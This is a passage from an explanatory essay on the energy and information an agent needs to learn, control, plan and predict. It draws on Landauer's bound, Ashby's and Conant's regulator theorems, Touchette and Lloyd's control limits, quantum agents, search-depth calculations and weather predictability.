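Takahashi and Hayashi build their limit on learned structure from this inequality. They represent the environment by a hidden variable Z, such as the layout of a maze, which produces the data that the agent sees. What the agent has learned is the mutual information between its internal state and Z, beyond whatever its earlier state already held. Since the agent knows Z only through the data, it cannot learn more about Z than about the data. If it acquires ΔI bits of structure, the heat is at least

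Q ≥ kT ln 2 × ΔI − TΔS,

where ΔS is the rise in the entropy of its memory, here in joules per kelvin.

The last term determines whether the limit constrains anything. In a closed cycle, ΔS is zero, which leaves the paper's cap of Q/(kT ln 2) bits. With blank memory, ΔS can be as large as the amount learned, so the minimum Q drops to zero.

Their Proposition 1 proves that a slow enough agent can take full advantage of this by copying each bit of its environment into blank memory with a reversible exclusive-OR. There is then no upper limit on the number of bits the agent can learn per joule.

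Takahashi and Hayashi present this as a warning about accounting. Any figure for energy efficiency depends on where one draws the boundary around what is counted. If blank memory crosses that boundary without being counted, the figure omits the energy used outside to prepare it. The same applies to Hanson's robot, whose "food" is blank tape on which it can write its garbage bits.

However, a blank one-terabyte drive at room temperature can save at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, so its value as fuel would hardly ever matter for a machine with a battery.

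The inequality can also underestimate the heat an agent releases. An agent may remember 100 bits about its data when only 10 of them concern the structure of the environment. If it later has to overwrite all 100, it releases at least ten times the minimum heat set by the limit on structure. It can avoid the excess by extracting the 10 bits and undoing the rest while the data are still available, as Hanson advises.

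### When a world model has a floor

Suppose a robot has a map of a billion cells, each equally likely to be free or occupied. In a building where nothing moves, the map requires no minimum power, however detailed it is or however long the robot keeps it. The robot could even clear the map without having to release any heat, by revisiting the rooms and undoing its measurements. If it moves to another building and reuses the memory without undoing them, it has to erase a billion bits, which releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹² joules of heat.

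Now suppose that each cell has a one per cent chance of changing each second, independently of the others, and that the robot updates its map every second. Each update makes 0.08 bits per cell obsolete, so the minimum power is 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ watts. A robot that cleared the whole map every second without comparing it with the new observations would need twelve times as much power. Storing the obsolete bits on a blank terabyte drive instead of erasing them could delay this heat for about 27 hours, after which the robot would need another drive or have to start erasing. If the cells changed by a rule that the robot knew exactly, the minimum would be zero again.

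An agent that reuses its memory in a world it can't fully predict therefore needs a minimum power to maintain its world model. This minimum is kT ln 2 times the number of bits per second that go out of date and that the agent can no longer infer or observe. The size of the model matters only through this rate, so a huge, detailed model of things that stay the same can have a lower minimum than a small record of something erratic. In Takahashi and Hayashi's closed cycle, every newly retained bit adds to the minimum energy because the agent must make room for it. If an agent learns something, uses it and then unlearns it while the evidence is still there, it retains nothing at the end and the minimum energy is zero.

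Calculating with an observation need not add to what the robot must erase either. If the robot keeps the old observation until it has undone every calculation that relied on it, only the observation remains to be erased. But long calculations make the robot keep the observation longer, which leaves more to erase. In the changing building, a record cleared after one second leaves 0.08 bits to erase. After a minute it leaves 0.94 bits, almost as much as if the robot could not check the record against the world at all.

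## How much must an agent know to act well, and what does acting on it cost?

An agent can reduce the power its world model needs by leaving things out. A machine that only has to keep a greenhouse warm doesn't need to know where every flowerpot stands. How much an agent can leave out depends on the task. Several theorems set a minimum, in bits, on the information a task requires, and the Landauer bound converts that minimum into joules.

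### A response for every disturbance

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, published the simplest of these theorems in 1956. Imagine that the greenhouse faces eight equally likely kinds of weather and that its controller has two settings. If, at any fixed setting, each kind of weather leads to a different temperature, then no way of choosing the settings can produce fewer than four temperatures. Holding a single temperature takes eight settings. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. In terms of entropy,

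H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response),

which here gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four equally likely temperatures.

The condition about fixed settings matters because thick walls can make different kinds of weather lead to the same temperature, so the controller needs fewer settings. A burrow likewise reduces the information an animal needs. The law also implies that each action uses few bits. A robot choosing among four moves uses at most two bits about the world in each choice, even if it had to observe much more to find them.

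Conant and Ashby (1970) later argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that good control also requires a model. They concluded that to regulate successfully and efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The best regulator leaves the outcome with the least entropy.

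Suppose that in frost the regulator sometimes uses a response that leads to 18 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 22. If 18 degrees is the more common outcome overall, the regulator should always use the first response in frost, because shifting probability from a less common outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state of the system. Where several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

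The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. The blog post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a function can give the same response in every state. If closing the shutters produced 18 degrees in any weather, the best regulator would be a permanently closed shutter, which would contain no information about the weather. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, because it rewards consistent outcomes even when they are bad. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would get a perfect score, in an example the post takes from Daniel Scholten.

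In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues doubt that the original theorem extends easily beyond its first setting, because artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own version concerns how an observer can interpret a successful agent. Neither theorem specifies how many bits an agent must store.

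### What feedback has to measure

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit that does involve a number of bits, and published it in 2000 in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They treated control as the removal of entropy from a system and proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller removes in one action after measuring the system, and ΔH_open is the most it could remove without measuring. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) gives the limit as the mutual information alone, which holds only if the controller can remove no entropy without measuring. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) includes both ΔH_open and I(X;C) in the limit.

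A switch that is equally likely to be up or down illustrates the theorem. If a controller can only flip the switch, flipping it blindly leaves its position just as uncertain. If the controller measures the position first and flips the switch only when it is up, it removes the full bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is right nine times out of ten, the measurement provides 0.53 bits of information, and the switch ends up down nine times out of ten, which lowers its entropy by the same 0.53 bits. But a controller with a spring that pulls the switch down from either position can remove the full bit without a sensor.

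The spring erases information, so the Landauer bound applies to it directly. A controller that measures first can avoid releasing heat when it acts, but it must then erase its record of the measurement, as Maxwell's demon must.

Repeated measurements bring diminishing returns. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that only information the controller did not already have lowers the system's entropy further. A second reading of the untouched switch, with the same sensor and an independent error, adds only 0.21 bits to the 0.53 bits from the first. The second record has 0.68 bits of entropy even when the first is known, so the minimum energy needed to erase it is about three times that needed to erase 0.21 bits.

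A controller that has to keep a system in place continually needs new information. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which in its most chaotic form takes each value x to 4x(1 − x). The value ¾ maps to itself, but any small deviation from it doubles at the next step, which adds one bit of uncertainty. A controller that can only nudge the value must therefore acquire at least one bit per step to hold it near ¾. If it reuses its memory and cannot undo its measurements, it releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per step. For control in continuous time, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) relates the information a controller needs to the rate at which the system's entropy would grow without control, and finds that the controller releases heat at a rate of at least kT times the flow of information into it.

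Controlling a deviation that doubles ten times a second requires at least ten bits of information per second, which takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ watts at room temperature. The required rate depends on how quickly the deviation grows, so a large, heavy system that drifts slowly needs less information per second than a small, jittery one.

### Why long goals need a world model

Holding a system steady takes no foresight. But an agent that can pursue many different goals over many steps must have a world model, a model that predicts what happens next, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models*. They reject Conant and Ashby's argument for the reason given in the blog post.

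The environment has a finite number of states. The agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the two together fix the probability of each possible next state. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching a door and then pressing a button, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest series. An agent has a maximum failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

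The proof uses the agent's choices to measure what it knows. Imagine a door that opens on some fraction p of pushes. The agent gets a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left-hand button and then have the door open on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have it open on more than 30. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier result. By changing the number 30 until the agent switches buttons, an experimenter can estimate p without looking inside the agent. The same method works for every transition in the environment, and the error in each estimate is at most

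√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The table gives this error for an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent and a transition that happens half the time. The last column roughly estimates how many bits the agent must hold about the transition's probability, based on the number of values it must tell apart.

| Goal depth | Largest error in the probability | Bits needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
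| 100 | 0.075 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 6.1 |

The allowed error halves when goals become about four times as deep, so each fourfold increase in depth requires about one more bit per probability. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must know a transition's probability to within 0.022 if its goals are 10,000 steps deep. But an agent can ignore rare events. At depth 100, the error allowed on a one-in-a-thousand transition is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent need not know that such a transition exists.

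The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such immediate goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities can't be inferred from its behaviour. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. The theorem is compatible with this claim for purely reactive machines, which may do well without a model, but not for machines that can take on long, varied goals.

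Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as goal depth increased.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. A randomising agent's behaviour reveals less about its model, but the agent still needs one. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement assumed, although Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only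 a small set.

None of this requires much energy at the bound. The test environment has at most 2,000 transition probabilities, which take up 12,000 bits at six bits each, and erasing the whole model once would take about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Because the probabilities never change, keeping the model current requires no minimum power. A realistic world has vastly more states, since even Theseus's small maze has about a trillion layouts. But the agent need not store a separate number for each layout if it knows the rule by which each wall moves, because it can then work out the probabilities when it needs them. The theorem sets a minimum for what the agent knows, but doesn't specify how compactly the agent stores this knowledge or whether it ever uses the model to plan.

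### The least work for a strategy

A world model is only part of what an agent needs in order to act. It also has to keep track of recent events and produce a response each time something happens. In *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, Jayne Thompson, Paul Riechers, Andrew Garner, Thomas Elliott and Mile Gu calculated the least work this takes. They define a strategy as a rule that gives the probability of each response to any input, given everything that has happened so far. The agent must respond to each input before it receives the next. Per step, the least work W satisfies

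W/(kT ln 2) ≥ h + I(Z;M) − H(Y|X).

Here h is the entropy of the place where the agent writes its response, before it writes anything. I(Z;M) is the mutual information between the latest exchange (input and response) and the agent's memory just afterwards. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the response when only the latest input is known.

The paper illustrates this with an interrogation. At each step Bob randomly asks Alice, the agent, either "Are you hungry?" or "Do you like sheep?" If he repeats the last question, she must give the same answer, and if he switches, her answer must be random. She therefore has to remember the last question and her answer, which takes two bits.

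The work follows from counting entropy before and after one step. The slot for the answer starts out random, so h is one bit.

| Entropy in bits | Classical Alice | Quantum Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Before: answer slot | 1 | 1 |
| Before: new question | 1 | 1 |
| Before: memory | 2 | 1 |
| Total before | 4 | 3 |
| After: question and answer | 2 | 2 |
| After: memory, given the question and answer | 0 | 0 |
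| Total after | 2 | 2 |
| Least work, in units of kT ln 2 | 2 | 1 |

Classical Alice's memory adds nothing to the total entropy afterwards because it is a copy of the question and answer. The entropy falls by two bits, so each answer takes at least 2 kT ln 2 of work, or 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

Some of this work goes into making the answers less random. Half of Bob's questions are repeats, to which Alice's answer is fixed, so a long series of answers averages half a bit of entropy per step, compared with one bit in the random slots. Removing that half bit takes 0.5 kT ln 2 per step, which someone with the record could in principle recover by letting the record become random again. The other 1.5 kT ln 2 is wasted. Alice's memory contains two bits about the last exchange but only half a bit about the next, so 1.5 bits are nonpredictive information.

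Alice could avoid most of the waste if Bob let her wait and answer several questions together. With ten questions, the waste would be 0.15 kT ln 2 per answer and the total 0.65 kT ln 2. Answering each question immediately wastes more because Alice must prepare for either question when Bob will ask only one. This extra waste remains even if she carries out every operation infinitely slowly.

*The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (Garner, 2021) shows that a machine that generates a pattern with no input, and so has no questions to answer, can be built to produce no waste. Such a machine's minimum waste is the information about the pattern's past that it holds and has to discard, but that never affects the pattern's future. Garner's design reduces this to zero by storing information about future output that doesn't follow from past output, so in effect it settles part of that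 output in advance. Thompson and colleagues rule this out for their agents, and choosing an answer in advance would be harder anyway for an agent that doesn't know the question.

They also assume that each input is random and independent of the last. An animal's or robot's inputs are partly predictable and partly the result of its own actions, so the minimum for a real agent could be quite different.

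### Causal states and quantum memory

An agent rarely has to remember the whole past, even if its strategy refers to all of it. A blackjack player who counts cards needs to know which cards remain, not the order in which the others appeared. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they call for the same responses, with the same probabilities, to every possible series of future inputs. Alice has four causal states, one for each combination of question and answer, and she needs to remember only the last exchange. Thompson and colleagues prove that, among classical agents, one that stores only its causal state does the least work.

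Even a causal state can contain more information than can be learned from the agent's future behavior. Suppose Alice has just said either that she is hungry or that she likes sheep, and Bob asks whether she is hungry. If she has just said she is hungry, she must answer yes. If she has just said she likes sheep, she answers yes half the time. Bob can therefore identify her earlier state if she says no, but he can't be sure of it if she says yes, and no series of questions is guaranteed to settle it. A classical Alice still stores the two states as fully distinct and later has to overwrite the difference.

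Even when the questions and answers are ordinary, Alice can use a quantum memory to store all four causal states in a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. Some of the states then partly overlap, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart. The states for the two answers to the same question stay fully distinct, because Bob could tell them apart by asking that question again. The qubit has only one bit of entropy, so the minimum work per answer falls from 2 to 1 kT ln 2 and the waste from 1.5 to 0.5 kT ln 2.

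A quantum agent can achieve a saving over every classical agent if the strategy meets two general conditions. It must have at least two causal states that no interrogation could distinguish with certainty, and some recent series of inputs and responses must change the odds that the agent is in one of them.

For some strategies, the saving from quantum memory has no upper limit. One example is reporting the position of a particle that drifts randomly around a ring. To report it to a precision of one part in a million, a classical agent has to store about 20 bits. If the particle typically moves a hundredth of the way round at each step, a quantum agent needs fewer than six, and greater precision hardly raises that number. But the classical agent needs so much memory only because the strategy requires exact probabilities. If it rounded the position to a thousandth of the ring, it would need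 ten bits, and its reports would be almost as good. In practice, approximating would often be an easier way to save energy than using quantum memory.

Nobody has yet built the quantum version. It would need a memory that stays undisturbed from one input to the next, and the calculation assumes that the used-up blank bits of many identical agents are reset together, very slowly. Alice would save 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per answer, many orders of magnitude less than the energy used by the cooling and control equipment that most quantum memories need today.

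### What a bit is worth

An agent that does less work may be no better off, because it may have given up information that would have helped it recover the energy. In 2018 Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to count only the information that matters to a system's survival, which they call semantic information. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) summarises it as the information about the environment that is causally necessary for the system to maintain its existence. The test is to imagine scrambling what the system knows, while leaving everything else alone, and to see whether it becomes worse at maintaining itself. A bird may starve if it forgets where its food is, but forgetting the pattern of the pebbles nearby makes no difference to its survival.

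The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is the same whether or not the bit helps an agent choose the right action. In a small example from Djordjevic, one agent learns the one bit that determines the right action, and another memorises an irrelevant bit. Over eight rounds each makes 16 erasures, so each releases at least 16 kT ln 2, but the first acts correctly every time and the second does no better than chance. The number of erasures is an assumption and a weak basis for comparing real learners. Still, the example shows that equal amounts of information can require the same minimum heat to erase but have entirely different value to an agent.

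For an animal looking for food, one can compare value and cost directly. Suppose that 1,000 joules of food, about a third of a blueberry, lies behind one of two bushes, and the animal has time to search only one. At the Landauer bound at room temperature, 1,000 joules would pay for

1,000 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³

erased bits. A robot could clear a map of a billion random bits every second for 11 million years with that much energy.

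An animal that guessed would find the food half the time, so knowing the right bush is worth 500 of the 1,000 joules on average. That is still about 1.7 × 10²³ times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. A smell that points to the right bush nine times out of ten carries 0.53 bits and is worth 400 joules. The remaining 0.47 bits, which would make the animal certain, add only 100 joules. In this example, the value of extra information falls quickly but stays far above the minimum energy needed to erase it.

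In Szilard's engine, by contrast, a bit yields no more work than erasing it requires, because the engine has to get its energy from random thermal motion. Food already contains usable energy, and the animal only has to find it. Information that helps locate a store of usable energy can therefore yield far more than kT ln 2 per bit. The Landauer bound would significantly affect a decision only if the expected gain were within a few multiples of kT, as it might be for a molecule-sized device.

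An animal can't use all the energy in its food to erase bits, since it also has to move and maintain its body. If it could spare a millionth of the 500 joules, it could erase 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bits at the bound. On hardware that used a billion times the bound per erased bit, it could erase only 170 million. That would be plenty for choosing between two bushes, but not for searching every route through a large forest.

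## How much deeper can an agent plan with more energy?

A planner that searches every route d steps ahead, with b options per step, examines about bᵈ positions. If each position takes an amount of energy e, a budget E reaches a depth of

d = ln(E/e) / ln b.

Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of energy. To look one step further, the planner needs b times the budget.

An illustrative calculation shows how slow this growth is. Suppose the planner has 35 options at each step, about as many as a chess player has legal moves, and erases 10⁴ bits for each position it examines. At the Landauer bound and room temperature, examining a position takes 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. One joule is enough to examine 3.5 × 10¹⁶ positions, or to plan about 11 steps ahead. The Sun's entire output over a year, roughly 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules, would be enough to plan about 33 steps ahead.

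Wasteful hardware also has a limited effect on planning depth, because depth grows with the logarithm of the available energy. A machine that uses a billion times the bound per erased bit can still plan about five steps ahead on one joule, six fewer than the ideal machine.

### Searching without erasing

On reversible hardware, a planner can undo its imagined moves instead of erasing 10⁴ bits per position. A planner with no opponent and no element of chance could try all 35¹¹ plans of eleven steps, storing only the best so far and undoing the rest. It would erase bits only when a new plan beat the stored one. If the plans come in random order, the nth plan has a 1/n chance of being the best yet, and these chances add up to about 39 replacements on average over the whole search. Each replacement erases about 57 bits for the old plan and, say, 32 for its score. The search therefore erases about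 3,500 bits, and its minimum heat falls from 2.8 joules to 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

A reversible search still takes just as many steps, and at a billion plans a second it would last three years. Real reversible hardware also loses some energy at every step. Reducing that loss increases planning depth logarithmically, as a bigger energy budget does, so a thousandfold reduction lets the agent plan about two steps deeper.

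A game against an opponent is harder to search this way, because the value of each move depends on the best reply to it, and so on down the tree. A program can clear the values at each level by running their calculation backwards, but it then does the work below that level twice. Over eleven levels, this multiplies the total work by 2¹¹, or 2,048. Extra memory would reduce the repetition.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a minimum power for intelligence from the opposite view of planning. Perrier scores an agent's intelligence, I, by its performance on a set of tasks, and assumes that

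I ≤ αN,

where N is the minimum number of irreversible bit operations and α is a constant. Each such operation releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which inefficient hardware multiplies by a factor F. Over a time τ, the power P per unit of intelligence is then at least F kT ln 2 / (ατ).

The bound follows easily from the assumption, so the assumption needs defending. Perrier justifies it by arguing that intelligent agents compare imagined futures, and that merging or forgetting those futures is irreversible. But imagined futures, unlike observations, come from the agent's own model, so the agent can clear them by running the model backwards. The solitary planner above finds the same plan and earns the same score whether it erases 10²¹ bits or 3,500. If it keeps its input and writes the answer into blank memory, it can even solve a task with N = 0, which contradicts the assumption for any finite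 α.

In a closed cycle N is not zero, because the agent must clear its outdated observations. Something like Perrier's bound might hold there, but it would limit how much new information the agent takes in rather than how far ahead it thinks. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how general the approach is. Another theorem in the paper, which caps intelligence per watt, can't be right as printed because its two sides have different units. The paper's premises give a cap of ατ/(kT ln 2), which is the original bound inverted, with F set to 1.

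### Looking at fewer futures

Planners usually gain more by examining fewer positions than by using less energy on each one. In a two-player game, one strong reply is enough to reject a move, so the program can skip the other replies. This method, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as a full search. If the program happens to try the best moves first, a ten-move search examines about 105 million final positions instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵. The effective branching factor falls from 35 to its square root, 5.9, so the program can search twice as deep with the same energy.

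A learned estimate of how good a position is lets the planner stop searching early. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ = 0.9. An error in an estimate made d steps ahead then counts for γᵈ as much in the present decision. Halving the error reduces its worst effect by as much as searching 6.6 steps deeper, which would take an exhaustive planner about 14 billion times the energy. Learning the estimate also takes energy, but the agent can reuse it in many later decisions.

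*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a model of experienced human players of four-in-a-row, a two-player game on a board of four rows and nine columns. The model combines a value estimate with selective search. It repeatedly picks a promising position and expands it by considering every legal move. After 636 expansions it reaches a depth of about five moves, so its effective branching factor is about 3.6 (3.6⁵ is roughly 600). A full search to that depth from an empty board would expand almost 1.5 million positions.

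Abstraction lets an agent plan further ahead by treating many elementary steps as one choice. Someone planning a journey chooses between the train and the plane, not between individual muscle movements. If each choice covers ten elementary steps, a search 11 choices deep extends 110 elementary steps ahead. The agent needs skills that carry out each choice reliably, and it may overlook a detail that ruins the plan.

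The table compares these methods, again with 10⁴ erased bits per position. The depths are in elementary steps.

| Method | One joule at a billion times the bound | One joule at the bound | The Sun's output over a year, at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 35 options | 5 | 11 | 33 |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best case | 10 | 21 | 66 |
| Selective search, effective branching 3.6 | 14 | 30 | 91 |
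| Exhaustive search over ten-step choices | 49 | 107 | 328 |

Selective search on the wasteful machine looks further ahead than exhaustive search on the ideal one. But it can miss a good move that looks bad at first.

When actions have uncertain results, the agent can also sample the possible results. If each of 35 actions has 1,000 possible results, every step has 35,000 branches. Sampling ten results per action reduces this to 350, so with one joule at the bound, the agent can plan 6.5 steps ahead instead of 3.6.

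### The hardest planning problems

Some planning problems probably have no good shortcut. Suppose an agent describes its world with n facts, each true or false, and each action changes a few of them. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve when its memory can grow no faster than some power of n but its time is unlimited. Nearly all computer scientists expect such problems to need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Part of the difficulty is that even the shortest plan may pass through a large share of all the possible combinations of facts, and 60 facts have about 10¹⁸ combinations.

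Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning even a limited number of steps ahead can be very hard if the agent sees only part of its surroundings, because it must plan for every series of observations it might receive. These are worst cases, and many real problems have structure that makes them much easier. A maze with 25 squares, for example, is easy however many paths run through it.

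Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng showed in 2002 that a planner can use a number of samples that doesn't depend on how many states the world has, even if there are infinitely many, but that grows exponentially with how far ahead it plans. Their planner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. It tries every action, samples a fixed number of next states for each, and repeats this from every sampled state down to a depth H. They also proved that, in the worst case, any planner that relies only on such a simulator must call it on the order of 2ᴴ times.

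The required depth H is the number of steps after which rewards become too small to matter. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of one per cent, H is about 44, which requires 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, calls. At 10⁴ erased bits per call, this takes half a millijoule at the Landauer bound and half a megajoule on hardware a billion times less efficient. With γ = 0.99, H is about 460, and the 10¹³⁸ calls required would be infeasible on any hardware.

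Complexity results of this kind limit how long a computation takes, not how much heat it releases by erasing information. Lange, McKenzie and Tapp's reversible machine could solve any PSPACE problem with little memory and without erasing its intermediate results, but it might take longer than the age of the universe.

### When another step isn't worth it

A simple rule gives the best depth. Let V be the value of starting to look ahead and c the cost of examining one position, in the same units. Suppose the value of each further step is γ times that of the step before, while its cost is b times as high. Looking to step d then adds value of about Vγᵈ at a cost of about cbᵈ. The agent should stop where the two are equal, which gives

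d = ln(V/c) / (ln b + ln(1/γ)).

With b = 3 and γ = 0.9, the denominator is 1.20. Cutting the energy per operation by a factor of 10⁸ therefore adds ln(10⁸)/1.20, or about 15 steps. Almost all of the denominator comes from branching, and if b were 35, the same improvement would add only five steps. An agent that predicts a single course of events has no branches, so the energy it uses per step stays constant and the improvement adds about 175 steps. More efficient computation therefore extends prediction much further than it extends the comparison of possible actions.

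For the animal that gains 500 joules of food by finding the right bush, the rule gives a best depth of about 37 steps at the Landauer bound, assuming 10⁴ erased bits per position. On hardware that uses a billion times as much energy, the best depth is about 20 steps. Both figures are overestimates, because they treat the start of the search as worth the full 500 joules.

The rule also assumes that the value of looking ahead declines smoothly. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles in which it doesn't. Participants traced a path through a grid to collect all the gems without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some puzzles, but in others it led to a dead end, and the player had to plan up to eight gems ahead. If a puzzle requires planning five gems ahead, considering the fourth may seem worthless until the player has considered the fifth.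 Participants tended to plan about as far ahead as each puzzle required.

Rational metareasoning is more flexible than this rule. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who developed it around 1990, treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice minus the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change the choice has no benefit, even if it reveals a lot. Their program for the board game Othello expanded a position only if the result seemed likely to improve its move enough to justify the time. Calculating the exact value of every computation would take longer than doing the computations, so such programs use crude estimates, for example by assuming that each computation will be the last.

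Psychologists call the same idea resource rationality, and explain people's behaviour as a good use of limited time and mental effort. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people playing four-in-a-row. They could not see what players imagined, so they fitted a search model to the moves and inferred planning depth from it. Experienced players planned further ahead than novices, and most estimates were between four and six plies (a ply is one move by one player). Players also planned more deeply when they had more time per move. Both findings fit the stopping rule if practice helps people judge positions quickly and dismiss poor moves. But neither shows that people were saving energy, since the experiments varied time and experience.

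AI language models seem to use extra computation differently. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row and reconstructed the search trees of the 14 that wrote out their full reasoning. The deepest line in a trace averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model. Models that considered more moves won more often, and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, searched more and won more at its higher effort setting. But depth didn't predict winning after controlling for breadth, and a formula that ignored everything beyond the first move best predicted the models' choices.

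For these models, then, more computation led to wider rather than deeper planning. The comparison with people is loose, because Chen and colleagues counted the moves that the models wrote down, while the human depths were estimated with a fitted model. The best-known models tested, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and newer ones may plan differently.

One well-known theory in this area uses the language of thermodynamics in a way that invites confusion. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed in 2013 that a decision-maker with limited resources maximizes a "free energy",

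F = Σ p U − (1/β) Σ p ln(p/p₀),

where U is the usefulness of each option, p₀ the probability of choosing it by default, and p its probability after deliberation. The second term is the cost of moving away from the defaults. It is an amount of information, which β converts into units of usefulness, and neither term is in joules. A player who starts with 35 equally likely moves and settles on one pays ln 35/β, whether the move came from an 11-step search or from a memorised table. The theory describes how strongly a choice depends on what is at stake, and doesn't measure the physical energy used in reaching it.

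### When the world becomes unpredictable first

Thinking further ahead is also pointless once the agent's predictions are no better than guesses. In a chaotic system whose errors double every T₂ seconds, predictions stay within a given tolerance for

T₂ log₂(tolerance / initial error).

If a robot's error in predicting an object's position doubles ten times a second, an initial error of a millimetre grows to a metre in one second. A sensor a thousand times more precise gives the robot one more second. After that, the robot does better to take a new measurement and replan than to compare more possible plans, because the differences between their predicted outcomes are only errors.

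*Prediction Accuracy Can Select the Scaling Law of Required Precision* (Kim, 2026) shows that the information an agent needs depends on what it wants to predict. In one exactly solvable system, a coarse prediction N steps ahead depends on a slow, steady drift and takes about log₂ N bits of information about the starting conditions. A finer prediction also depends on a chaotic variable and takes about 3N bits if errors double at each step. For 1,000 steps, the coarse prediction takes about 10 bits and the fine one about 3,000. Erasing 3,000 bits at the Landauer bound takes almost no energy, but the agent would have to measure three quantities to about 300 decimal places each, which no instrument can do.

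Weather is the best-studied example. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) reports that errors in atmospheric models double every two to three days, or three to five times during a ten-day forecast. At that rate, measurements ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by about eight days.

A fixed doubling time is a simplification, though. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts an early estimate that errors in large-scale circulation double in five days with a doubling time of a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors spread from small structures to large ones, so each refinement of the observations extends the forecast by less than the one before. Under a simple theory of turbulence, halving the size of the smallest observed structure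 would add 63 per cent as much forecasting time as the previous halving did, so infinitely many halvings would add only 2.7 times as much as the first. On this view, even perfect instruments and unlimited computing power could not extend detailed forecasts beyond some fixed limit, which meteorologists have usually put at about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They took initial conditions from a standard reconstruction of past weather and adjusted them until GraphCast's forecast best matched the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average ten-day error by 86 per cent. In 61 of these cases, run at higher numerical precision, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than unadjusted ones for 33.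 The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in the reconstruction. Vonich and Hakim concluded that the atmosphere itself is probably predictable for at least that long at large scales.

Forecasters could not use this method, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. It may also adjust the initial conditions to compensate for GraphCast's faults. When the same conditions were used in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

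AI weather models may also leave out the process behind the two-week limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow much more slowly in these models than in physics-based ones, and attributed this to training data that omit small, fast structures. They ran four versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days, although errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in physics-based models. The one-hour version may have done worse partly because it takes 24 times as many steps. But in a controlled test on a simple mathematical system with fast and slow parts, a network given only the slow part also predicted that part much better than a network given both.

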